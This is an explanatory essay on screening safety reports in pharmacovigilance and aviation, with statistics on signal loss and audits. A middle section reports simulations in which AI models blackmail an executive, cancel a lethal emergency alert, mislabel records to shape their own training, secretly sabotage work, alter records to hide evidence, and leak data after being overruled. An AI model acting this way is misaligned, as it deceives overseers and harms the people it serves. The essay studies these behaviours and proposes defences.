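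Drug regulators have worked with such reports since the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when a sedative caused severe birth defects. The monitoring of drug harms, called pharmacovigilance, relies heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or company describes something bad that happened after someone took a drug. The reporter does not have to prove that the drug caused it.

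### Comparing one drug with all the others

A raw count of reports is hard to interpret, because a popular drug attracts more of them and the reports don't show how many people took it. Disproportionality analysis gets around this by comparing shares. It asks whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all other drugs. In this invented example the event is a nosebleed:

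| | Nosebleed | No nosebleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | a = 6 | b = 594 | 600 |
| All other drugs | c = 300 | d = 99,700 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)).

Nosebleeds appear in 1% of the new drug's reports and 0.3% of other drugs' reports, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3.3. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, a study of a rare reaction to psychiatric drugs, gives the common rule that such a result is a signal if there are at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4.

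Chi-square measures how far the table is from what one would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. With a correction for small numbers, it is

χ² = N × (|ad − bc| − N/2)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

where N is the total number of reports. The example gives 7.5, so the nosebleeds meet all three conditions. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* adds a fourth, that the 95% confidence interval for the PRR must lie above 1. Here it runs from about 1.5 to 7.4, so the drug passes, but the true ratio is very uncertain.

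A signal is only a reason to investigate. If the drug had no effect, 600 reports would be expected to include 1.8 nosebleeds, and six or more would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But a regulator checks many combinations of drugs and events. Among 10,000 harmless combinations like this one, about 100 would reach six cases by chance. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* therefore also corrects for the number of combinations tested. A ratio can also be high for reasons other than harm from the drug, such as a news story that prompts people to report.

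### Six reports, then two

If a triage system screened reports before they entered the database, it could discard four of the six as minor. One nosebleed lasted two minutes, one patient was also taking aspirin, one had a history of nosebleeds, and one report gave no dates. A reviewer who checked any of these decisions would probably agree with it. But the drug would then have two cases in 596 reports, with a PRR of 1.1 and a chi-square close to zero.

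Even two discards would have been enough to lose the signal. With five cases left, chi-square is 4.0, which just meets the rule. With four, it falls to 1.6, although the PRR is still 2.2. If the system discards each of the six reports independently with a probability of 20%, it loses the signal about a third of the time. An audit of individual reports would find that the system kept 80% of them, even though it would keep only about two-thirds of such signals.

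These figures assume that the 300 reports for other drugs stay in the database, perhaps because they arrived before the triage system. If triage had discarded two-thirds of those as well, the PRR would still be about 3.3, but the signal would disappear anyway because two cases are too few and chi-square would be only 1.3. Discarding reports evenly does less damage when the numbers are larger. A drug with 60 cases in 6,000 reports would still have 20 cases after losing two-thirds of them, easily enough to raise a signal.

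The cost-based threshold described earlier doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on an estimate of the harm from closing a single item. For a nosebleed report, that harm depends on how many similar reports arrive and what happens to them, and nobody knows either when the first one comes in.

Counting reports before sorting them is safer than sorting first. Software can record the drug and the event from every report before anyone decides which reports a person should read. Staff save nearly as much time, and six reports of nosebleeds, for example, would still be counted. This works only if the software records the reports correctly and no later step removes them.

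### Software that handles drug reports

The fullest recent account of such software is *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by experts from regulators, drug companies and universities for the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). It dates the first use of simple AI in the field to the late 1990s, when organizations began using disproportionality analysis to decide which combinations of drug and event specialists should examine.

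Software now also works on individual reports, before anyone counts them. One early step is to check that a report is valid, which generally means that it identifies a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and an event. Another is to rank reports by seriousness, so that a death comes before a rash. CIOMS lists the Swedish Medical Products Agency and some drug companies as routine users of automated triage for individual reports. None of its eight case studies covers validity checks or seriousness ranking, but several give error rates for related tasks:

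| Task | Measured result | What an error does to the count |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from incoming reports with GPT-4, in a drug company's trial | People had to correct an average of 2.4 of 69.4 data points per report | A wrong drug or event puts the report in the wrong cell of the table |
| Finding duplicates, in an early study of one regulator's system | Found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports, but only 13% among reports on biologics (drugs made from living cells) | A missed duplicate inflates the count, and a false match removes a real case |
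| Judging whether a drug caused an event, in a test on 20,000 cases | Recognized 90% of the links that medical experts had accepted; 78% of the links it proposed were ones they had accepted | None, unless rejected reports leave the count |

In the first of these, a person checked every report, so the errors did not reach the database. The company estimated a 39% saving in time with this full checking in place. Checking less would save more time but let some errors through.

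Duplicate removal affects the count most directly, because it is meant to remove reports. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same nosebleed. If two of the six reports in the example were duplicates, the signal was false and removing them is correct, but if the software merged reports from two different patients, it has removed real evidence.

Duplicates are also rare among all possible pairs of reports. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of the reports in a database of one million have a duplicate, only one in 10 million randomly chosen pairs is a real match. The early version of the regulator's system therefore used a strict standard for matches. It missed many duplicates, but 95% of its matches among vaccine reports and all of its matches among biologics reports were correct. Later versions performed better. By July 2025 the system had screened more than 30 million old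 reports, and it continues to screen about 8,000 new ones a day.

Nobody can check that many decisions by hand. According to CIOMS, the regulator does not yet have a solid plan for checking the system's quality in routine use, and nobody has investigated how removing duplicates affects the search for signals. The regulator considers the risk eliminated where reviewers examine a group of reports and can correct the software, but it has not finished assessing the risk to the automated counts, where no person looks at individual reports.

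Another experiment tried to dismiss signals automatically, using reports on the migraine drug galcanezumab. If a patient had also taken another drug whose label already listed the reported event, the software treated that drug as an alternative cause and removed the report before rerunning the analysis. This eliminated 13% to 20% of the signals, depending on the comparison drug.

Each removal had a sensible reason, as in the nosebleed example. Many of the signals were probably false, and dismissing them saves experts a lot of work. But a patient can take two drugs that both cause nosebleeds. The published results show how much work the method saved but not how many real signals it lost, and the researchers said the method still needed validation.

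### Low stakes for each report, high stakes for the total

Regulators use this software themselves and also oversee companies that use it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Lareb, the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre, use AI to search the medical literature for possible side effects. An EMA paper from September 2024 says companies may take a more flexible approach to AI in pharmacovigilance than in other areas, for example when scoring the severity of reports. The companies remain responsible for validating and monitoring the AI.

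The US Food and Drug Administration suggested in 2023 that AI could help prioritize reports and determine how serious they are. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI in regulatory decisions about drugs, which does not cover AI that only makes operations more efficient. The agency proposes rating the risk of an AI model by how much a decision depends on it and how bad a wrong decision would be. CIOMS recommends a similar approach.

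Rating risk by the consequences of a single wrong decision makes sense for most medical decisions. But wrongly discarding one report of a minor nosebleed has almost no consequences, so a company could honestly rate its triage system as low risk even though thousands of such decisions might together hide a dangerous drug.

A better test would measure lost signals instead of lost reports. The company could take past cases in which a drug turned out to be harmful, run the original reports through the triage system, and see whether each signal still appears and how much later. CIOMS already recommends testing signal detection methods, which run after triage, on historical signals instead of well-known side effects, because people report the two differently. Historical signals would not include harms that nobody discovered, so the company would still need to sample discarded reports.

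### How NASA screens aviation reports

In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of a TWA airliner near Washington that December, but United had shared the information only within the company. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both events in the history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send NASA confidential reports of unsafe events and conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, helps fund the system.

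The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023, an average of 408 per working day. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, assign it to broad categories and decide how to handle it. They combine reports of the same event and choose some for detailed analysis, which may include a telephone call to the reporter. Those reports then go into a public database without identifying details.

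The briefing does not give the share of reports that get the full analysis. An older InvestigateWest article puts it at 20% and quotes the system's director, Linda Connell, as saying that its funding had been flat since 1997. If that share still held in 2023, about 21,000 of that year's reports got the full analysis and about 85,000 did not.

ASRS keeps the broad categories for every report, but the internal file that covers all reports leaves out the reporters' narratives, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, writing about data from 2008 to 2011. NASA destroys the originals to protect the people who wrote them. Analysts can therefore count how often an existing category occurs, but to count something the categories don't record, they have only the narratives that colleagues selected for full analysis. Because colleagues selected these by judgment, they may not be representative of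 the rest.

ASRS is well suited to hazards that a single report can reveal. By the end of 2023 it had issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. One recent alert led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted cross marking closed pavement. Finding a pattern across many reports usually depends on someone deciding to look for it. The FAA asked ASRS staff for 58 searches of the database between 2014 and 2023, though it could also search the public version itself.

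Software could label every narrative before NASA destroys it. Jansen (2022) describes machine learning that NASA has spent many years developing for commercial aviation safety and has applied to data including ASRS reports. Language models could in principle apply new categories without training on thousands of labelled examples, but their error rates would matter a great deal for counting.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 reports in a year concern helicopters flying too close to airliners. Software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would flag 90 of these and wrongly flag 999 others, 1,089 in total. If the real number doubled the next year, the total would rise only 8%, to 1,178. A drop in specificity from 99% to 98.9% would add about 100 reports, more than the doubling did. An update to the software could therefore create a false trend or hide a real one, unless analysts ran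 the old and new versions on the same reports.

### 15,214 close encounters near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, according to testimony by the head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents (NTSB, 2026). All 67 people aboard died.

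Investigators then looked at earlier records and found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial aeroplanes near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 13 a day (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters that the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time" (FlightGlobal). The United States has several such systems, including separate ones for airline staff and controllers, so the data did not necessarily come from ASRS.

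According to Gizmodo, the FAA was supposed to review helicopter routes every year, but investigators found no evidence that it had done so. It reviewed near-collisions case by case. The NTSB found that the probable cause included the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach and the failure to review routes and available data regularly.

Reviewers can judge each case reasonably and still miss a danger like this. Suppose each of the 85 closest encounters had a 1-in-100 chance of ending in a collision. A reviewer looking at any one of them could correctly conclude that the aircraft had missed each other and usually would. But the chance of at least one collision in 85 such encounters is 57%. The 1-in-100 figure is invented, and the real risk may have been much lower. Even at 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one collision is about 8%, which is very high for an accident that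 could kill everyone on an airliner.

Most pilots would find a gap of less than 200 feet alarming, so the 85 encounters were not really weak signals. The other 15,129 are more like the nosebleed reports and are also harder to interpret. There was about one close-proximity event for every 62 commercial flights, and many may have been routine passes in which the pilots could see each other. To judge whether the number was excessive, the FAA would have needed the same figures for other airports with helicopter routes, just as a drug regulator needs the bottom row of the table.

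Investigators also made this count after the accident, at the airport where it happened, so hindsight makes the number look more telling than it might have in 2023. But people had already raised the danger without it. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* reports that the FAA failed to act on repeated warnings and on data showing a growing risk. The final report, published in February 2026, also criticized controllers' heavy reliance on pilots to keep aircraft apart by sight (Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026)) and poor sharing of information between the FAA and the Defense Department (FedScoop). A count might have made the earlier warnings harder to dismiss, but managers might still not have acted on it.

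The FAA has since reduced arrivals per hour and restricted helicopter traffic around the airport, according to a Reuters report relayed by Air Data News. The agency could also adopt a fixed rule like the one for drug signals. For example, if a route had more than five encounters in a year within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, the rule could require a review within a month. If the encounters near Washington had been evenly spaced, they would have triggered that review in about three months.

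The number five is arbitrary, and it is easy to choose a number that would have worked for a past accident. The FAA would have to test the rule on several years of data from other airports to see how many reviews it would require. A rule that compared each month only with the month before would be less useful, because a route that was equally dangerous every month would never trigger it.

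## Whether a misaligned AI system could mute warnings on purpose

A rule that counts near misses works only if whatever files the reports has no reason to leave some out. Software that loses warnings by accident, because of how its developers trained it, has no such reason. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend, might have one. For such a system to mute warnings deliberately and go unnoticed, five things would have to be true:

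1. AI systems decide which warnings people in the organization see.
2. One of these systems has an aim that certain warnings threaten. A report about the system's own faults, for example, could lead staff to retrain or replace it.
3. The system can recognize those warnings.
4. When it mutes them, the result looks like ordinary error.
5. Nobody else looks at the items it discards.

AI systems can determine what people see. Sophos's software, for instance, closed most alerts before any analyst saw them. But an organization can make an exception for the warnings that matter most here, which are complaints about the triage software itself. It could give staff a separate address for them and have a person read everything that arrives there.

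### An emergency alert that models cancelled

The best-known evidence that a model might act against unwelcome warnings comes from *Agentic misalignment*, a paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It describes 2025 simulations with 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that read all of a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then read that the company was changing direction, that an executive would replace it that day with a model with opposite goals, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

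A more extreme version involved a warning. The executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert had gone to the emergency services. Alex could cancel alerts, but its instructions said to do so only if it was certain that an alert was false. Cancelling this one would kill the executive. Anthropic ran the test 100 times with each model:

| Model | Runs in which it cancelled the alert |
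|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 0% |

Anthropic left out models that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time when they had no conflict with the executive, because those models had probably misunderstood the situation, so confusion probably doesn't explain the high rates among the rest. In one run, GPT-4.5 wrote that stopping the dispatch was "essential to prevent Kyle's rescue", so it had recognized the alert as genuine.

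The researchers supplied the motive, however. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict from the blackmail test, no model blackmailed anyone. The tests are good evidence that some models will act on a motive they are given, but weak evidence about how often a model would acquire one in ordinary use.

Anthropic called the alert scenario extremely contrived, and the programmer Simon Willison called it "particularly contrived". The researchers deliberately closed off harmless ways for the models to reach their goals. They also put the important facts close together, which may have prompted the models to use all of them.

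Newer Claude models do much better on the blackmail test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on the test. This result does not cover the emergency alert.

A perfect score can also be misleading. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model on scenarios like the test lowered the measured rate of misaligned behaviour without improving the model's behaviour on other tests. Among its released models, Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 this way, so this training can't explain the scores of later models.

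Models may also behave better in a test because they recognize it as a test. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Sonnet 4, was 79%, so most of the improvement probably doesn't come from recognizing the test.

### Labels that changed with their consequences

A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to triage because it had models sort records, though it did not repeat the emergency-alert test. Each model read transcripts of another AI model at work and labelled them "compliant" or "non-compliant", depending on whether that model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". Some of the instructions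 concerned experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others concerned surveillance of citizens.

In one version, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models. In another, it did not mention how they would use the labels. The Claude models gave the wrong label this often:

| Model | Told that the correct label would discourage refusals | Not told how developers would use the labels |
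|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 22% |

The researchers then reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would discourage refusals. Wrong labels fell to 3% for Opus 4.8 and 17% for Mythos Preview, although the transcripts and the correct answer had not changed. This is fairly direct evidence of an aim, if having an aim means only that a system's answers depend on their consequences. There is also evidence that the models could recognize the records that mattered, because some models noted the refusal in their reasoning before giving the wrong label.

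When the researchers added an option to decline to answer, the Claude models mostly used it, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 27% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 17% of the time. A stricter definition of "compliant" also reduced the Claude models' rate of wrong labels, to between 7% and 23%.

Four models from other developers gave the wrong label 1% to 14% of the time in the version that produced the highest rates for Claude. This does not show that they are safer in general, because the researchers chose subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important. Other models might behave as Claude did if the subjects were different.

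In a longer task, a model tested another model's behaviour, wrote a report on it and then chose a label. When the correct label would have discouraged refusals, Opus 4.6 chose the wrong one in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten and GPT-5.4 in none. In one run, Opus 4.6 described the refusal accurately in its report but chose the label "compliant". A manager who opened only reports labelled "non-compliant" would have missed that refusal.

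These wrong labels would have affected training data, whereas a wrong label in triage can keep a warning from reaching a person. The models were also protecting refusals that many people would defend. The idea that a model would mute reports of its own faults is still conjecture, although some of Opus 4.8's reasoning described the correct label as training "future versions of me".

An organization can make such behaviour less likely by not telling the software how it will use the results. In the experiment, leaving out the sentence explaining this cut wrong labels by more than half for every Claude model. This would work less well for a complaint about the triage system itself, because the complaint may reveal what is at stake.

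### Why silence is hard to interpret

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a sender cannot hide bad news by reporting nothing if everyone knows that the sender has the information and could prove it at no cost.

In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so those above 2.9 would do better to reveal theirs. The remaining silent students then average 2.45, and those above 2.45 reveal their grades too. This continues until silence suggests the worst possible grade.

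Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why managers may nevertheless keep information to themselves. In the model that Smith presents, the sender may have no information and cannot prove it. Let p be the probability of that, μ the average of all values, T the value below which informed senders stay silent, F(T) the share of values below T, and L the average of those values. The best estimate of a silent sender's value is then

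(p × μ + (1 − p) × F(T) × L) / (p + (1 − p) × F(T)).

T equals this estimate, because a sender at T gains nothing by either disclosing or staying silent. If one in five students has no grades to show, for reasons unrelated to ability, T is about 2.62. Students with lower grades stay silent, and an employer treats every silent student as a 2.62. A student with a 2.0 therefore gains by staying silent, because the employer can't tell them apart from students who have no grades to show.

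Triage is more like Dye's case. A manager who receives no reports of faults in the triage software can't tell whether there were any. If such a report comes in during 5% of weeks, and honest software passes on 90% of the reports, the manager would see one about every 22 weeks. If the software muted them all, the manager would have to wait 66 weeks for a silence that honest software would produce less than 5% of the time.

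*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists two other reasons why hiding can succeed: disclosure may be costly, and receivers may be naive. Both apply to triage. Every escalated item takes up an analyst's time, so the software is supposed to hold most items back. In the experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), many people were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Managers rarely get feedback on closed items, and most probably don't suspect triage software of having anything to hide.

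Even if someone finds a muted warning, it may look like an ordinary mistake. The AI agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested closed so many attack alerts that a deliberate closure would hardly stand out. Models can also conceal deliberate interference. In 11 of 20 runs of another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with a training project it had objected to while presenting the work as legitimate. Kimi K2.6 made one unauthorized change without disclosing it, and the other ten models never interfered secretly. But these experiments did not test whether a reviewer could tell a deliberate closure from a careless one.

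An organization can make warnings harder to hide by keeping a record of everything it receives. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund that shows investors its recent returns and leaves out a bad start. The investors don't notice the gap because they don't know when the fund began trading. Similarly, an organization can save a copy of every incoming item before the triage software handles it, so that people can check whether any warnings are missing.

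But the copies help only if someone reads a sample of the items that the software closed. The organization alone decides whether anyone else looks at those items, so this is the easiest of the five conditions to break. A second copy of the same model would be a poor choice of reader because it may have the same aim.

### When the operator gives the order

A manager can also instruct software to suppress complaints, in which case the software needs no motive of its own. People followed such orders long before AI. The Thiokol engineer who wrote the memo on closing the O-ring problems said he did it because he was asked to. But an engineer may refuse or tell a colleague. Models can also refuse, though they differ greatly in how often they do.

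Lynch and colleagues tested this with a fictional founder who was closing his company and had an AI agent tell investors that they would share $180,000. The company's files showed a $35,000 payment to the founder, and one investor wrote to ask why the total was so low. In one run, GPT-5.5 drafted a reply that did not mention the payment, and later removed the payment from a company file at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

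In 119 of 260 runs across 13 models, the agent created or altered records in ways that could hide evidence against the founder. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

Sonnet 4.6 was also among the models that most often gave wrong labels to protect refusals, whereas DeepSeek V4 seldom did. An organization that chose the most obedient model to avoid hidden aims might therefore get one that suppresses complaints when asked. Two simulations are too few to establish a general trade-off, and Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit it neatly. It gave wrong labels in only 1% of cases and tampered with records in 6 of 20 runs, but it sabotaged the training project more often than any other model.

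A model that refuses to hide a warning can cause other problems. In a simulation set at Anthropic, a colleague asked Claude Opus 4.5 to move awkward safety results into a personal archive. It reasonably refused and reported the matter to the company's leaders. After they told it to drop the subject, it tried to email confidential details to outside auditors.

An operator's order to mute warnings should be easier to find than a model's own aim to do so, because someone has to write the order into the software's instructions. The organization can find the order if it keeps every version of those instructions and lets someone outside the operator's control read them. The remedy depends on the source, since a manager can give the same order to a replacement model, and an aim that came from training will remain after an instruction is deleted.

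### Contrived tests, missing cases and simpler explanations

The labelling experiment is less open to the criticism that the tests are contrived, because the task was routine and the model had a way to decline. But the prompt was unusual in stating what the label would do to future models, and in one run Opus 4.7 described the request as "designed to manipulate my training". When the researchers left out the consequence, the errors they examined mostly came from loose readings of the definition, such as counting a refusal as compliance with some higher rule. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that a model will distort a routine task when it hasn't been told the consequence.

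There is also no confirmed case of an AI system muting warnings for its own ends in real use. AI agents have done other harmful things that nobody asked for. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Lynch and colleagues mention an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code.

If deliberate muting looks like ordinary error, we should expect few confirmed cases even if it happens, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence against it. An unexplained missed warning is also only weak evidence for it, since ordinary error could be the cause. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, so it needs support from tests whose results could have counted against it, such as the labelling experiment.

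The behaviour in the 2025 tests also has simpler explanations. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in safety training, which for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model played an email agent in a crisis, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI it played had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

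This convincingly explains the blackmail, and it suggests that a routine queue of tickets would lead to less of this behaviour than a dramatic office scenario. It explains the wrong labels less well, because they changed with the stated consequence while the transcripts stayed the same. Those labels may also come from training, if Claude learned to value certain refusals and then protected them where nobody intended it to. That would still be misalignment under the definition above, although much less sinister than a plan to escape correction.

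An organization could test its triage software for deliberate muting with pairs of invented reports. The reports in each pair would describe the same fault in the same words, but one would attribute it to the triage software and the other to an unrelated program. Software that loses reports by accident should close both kinds about equally often. If the true closure rates were 20% and 10%, the organization would need about 200 reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

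If triage software dismissed invented complaints about itself more often than other invented reports, that would not prove it was protecting itself. Analysts may have dismissed real complaints about the software for years, and a model trained on their decisions would do the same. That would still be a serious fault, even if the software had no aim of its own. Finding no difference would be reassuring only if the software had treated the invented reports as real.

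## Estimating how many real warnings triage discards

Few organizations know how many real warnings their triage software closes in an ordinary month, because they investigate only the items it passes on. Testing the software with pairs of invented reports can show whether it treats complaints about itself differently, but can't measure how many real warnings it closes.

### Verification bias

Analysts who investigate every escalated alert can calculate triage's precision but not its false-negative rate, which also depends on how many of the closed alerts were real. If they count only the problems found through escalated alerts, triage will seem to have caught all of them.

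*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test looks more sensitive than it is when only patients who test positive have the definitive examination. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which a clinic scans 500 people for cancer and 100 have abnormal scans. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

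But the 40 people represent 400, so their 5 cancers suggest about 50 in the whole group. In the same way, 50 cancers in 75 biopsies suggest about 67 among the 100 people with abnormal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

This correction depends heavily on a few people. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no false negatives. They calculate that one false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%. The estimate from a heart study with 32 false negatives was much more stable, since eight more would have lowered it only from 65% to 62%.

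The correction also assumes that the people with normal scans who had biopsies were typical of those who did not. The equivalent assumption is doubtful in triage, because an analyst who reopens a closed alert has usually noticed something odd. Scaling up from those alerts would overestimate the number of real warnings missed.

### Rereading a random sample

An organization can estimate how many real warnings its triage discards by reading a random sample of closed items. Lawyers have a lot of experience with this, because they use software to decide which of a lawsuit's documents to review and then have to show that they found most of the relevant ones. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. In triage, the equivalent elusion rate is the share of discarded items that were real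 problems.

Suppose an auditor reads n discarded items and finds no real problem. If the true elusion rate is e, the chance of that result is

(1 − e)ⁿ,

which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is below 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody suffered during a trial.

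Suppose a company's triage software discards 1,000,000 items in a year and passes on 200 real problems. If auditors read 3,000 of the discards and find no real problems, the elusion rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 missed problems. The software would then have caught 200 of 1,200 real problems, a recall of 17%.

To show that recall is at least 90%, meaning that the software missed no more than 22 problems, the company would have to check a sample of about 135,000 items and find no problems among them. (The exact number is nearer 122,000, because the sample would be a sizeable part of the pile.) At five minutes each, reading 135,000 items would take more than 1,400 eight-hour shifts. Even then, good software would usually fail. If it had missed only ten problems (95% recall), there would be only a 23% chance that the sample contained none of them. An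 audit that the company can afford may therefore reveal terrible triage, but it can't confirm that the triage is good.

Recall can be far below 100% even when an audit of the discarded items finds no misses. In an example from Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and leaves 3,000 more among 100,000 others, so its recall is 25%. An auditor who read 100 of the documents left behind would find nothing relevant about 5% of the time, and the simplest estimate of recall would then be 100%. Webber adds that people who evaluate their own work have an incentive to read fewer documents, because a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a miss. Reporting the upper bound as well removes this incentive, since the bound gets worse as the sample shrinks.

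Fixed sample sizes don't solve the problem either. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes lawyers' "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In a pile of a million documents, that margin is 20,000 documents. This is the worst case, and a sample with no misses would give a much tighter bound, but even that bound would allow up to 1,250 missed documents. Depending on the lawsuit, those could be trivial or most of the evidence.

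### Sampling by score

Most discarded items have very low scores, so an auditor who samples them at random spends nearly all their time on obviously harmless ones. It is more efficient to sample a larger share of the items that just missed the threshold and correct for this in the estimate. Each missed problem the auditor finds counts as 1/π problems, where π is the probability that the item was sampled. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

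Suppose the company's software missed 50 problems and the auditor has time for 10,000 items:

| Score | Discarded items | Missed problems | Items the auditor reads | Misses the auditor should expect to find | Each one counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 45 | 8,000 | 18 | 2.5 |
| Lower | 980,000 | 5 | 2,000 | about 0.01 | 490 |

The auditor would typically find about 18 misses and estimate a total of 45, close to the true number. A plain random sample of 10,000 would contain no misses about 60% of the time. If it did contain any, each would count as 100, so the estimate would be at least double the true number.

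This works only if the score is informative, and the score is part of what the auditor is checking. Suppose the software also missed 50 attacks of an unfamiliar kind and gave them all scores near zero. The auditor would have only about a 10% chance of reading even one. After finding no misses among the lower scores, the auditor could set an upper limit of only 1,470 misses there, whereas a random sample of 10,000 with no misses would have set a limit of 300 for the whole pile. An auditor who never reads the lowest-scoring items learns nothing about them, because weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being selected.

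Breast screening is a real example of misses with low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of software that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. But among cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, the older version gave the top score to 45.0% and the newer one to 44.5%. An auditor who reread only the top-scoring mammograms would have missed more than half of these cancers, though some of them may not have been visible at the time. A hospital that judged the upgrade only by detected cancers would have seen a clear improvement, even though the newer version did not give the top score to more of the cancers screening had missed.

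### Comparing two channels

An organization can also estimate how many real warnings it misses from the overlap between two channels, without rereading anything. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose automatic triage found 40 real problems last year, and staff who reported problems directly found 30. Of these, 20 were the same. The staff therefore found half of the problems that triage had found. If they found half of all problems, their 30 must be half of 60. The general formula is

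total = (found by the first channel × found by the second) / found by both,

or 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the channels found 50 different problems, which leaves 10 that nobody has seen.

The calculation assumes that finding a problem through one channel makes it no more or less likely that the other will find it. Usually both find the conspicuous problems and miss the obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. In the extreme case, a subsidiary that neither channel covers might have 40 more problems. The formula would still give 60, but the true total would be 100, with 50 problems unseen instead of 10.

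Poor record-keeping has the opposite effect. If clerks recognize only 15 of the 20 shared problems as the same, the estimate rises to 80.

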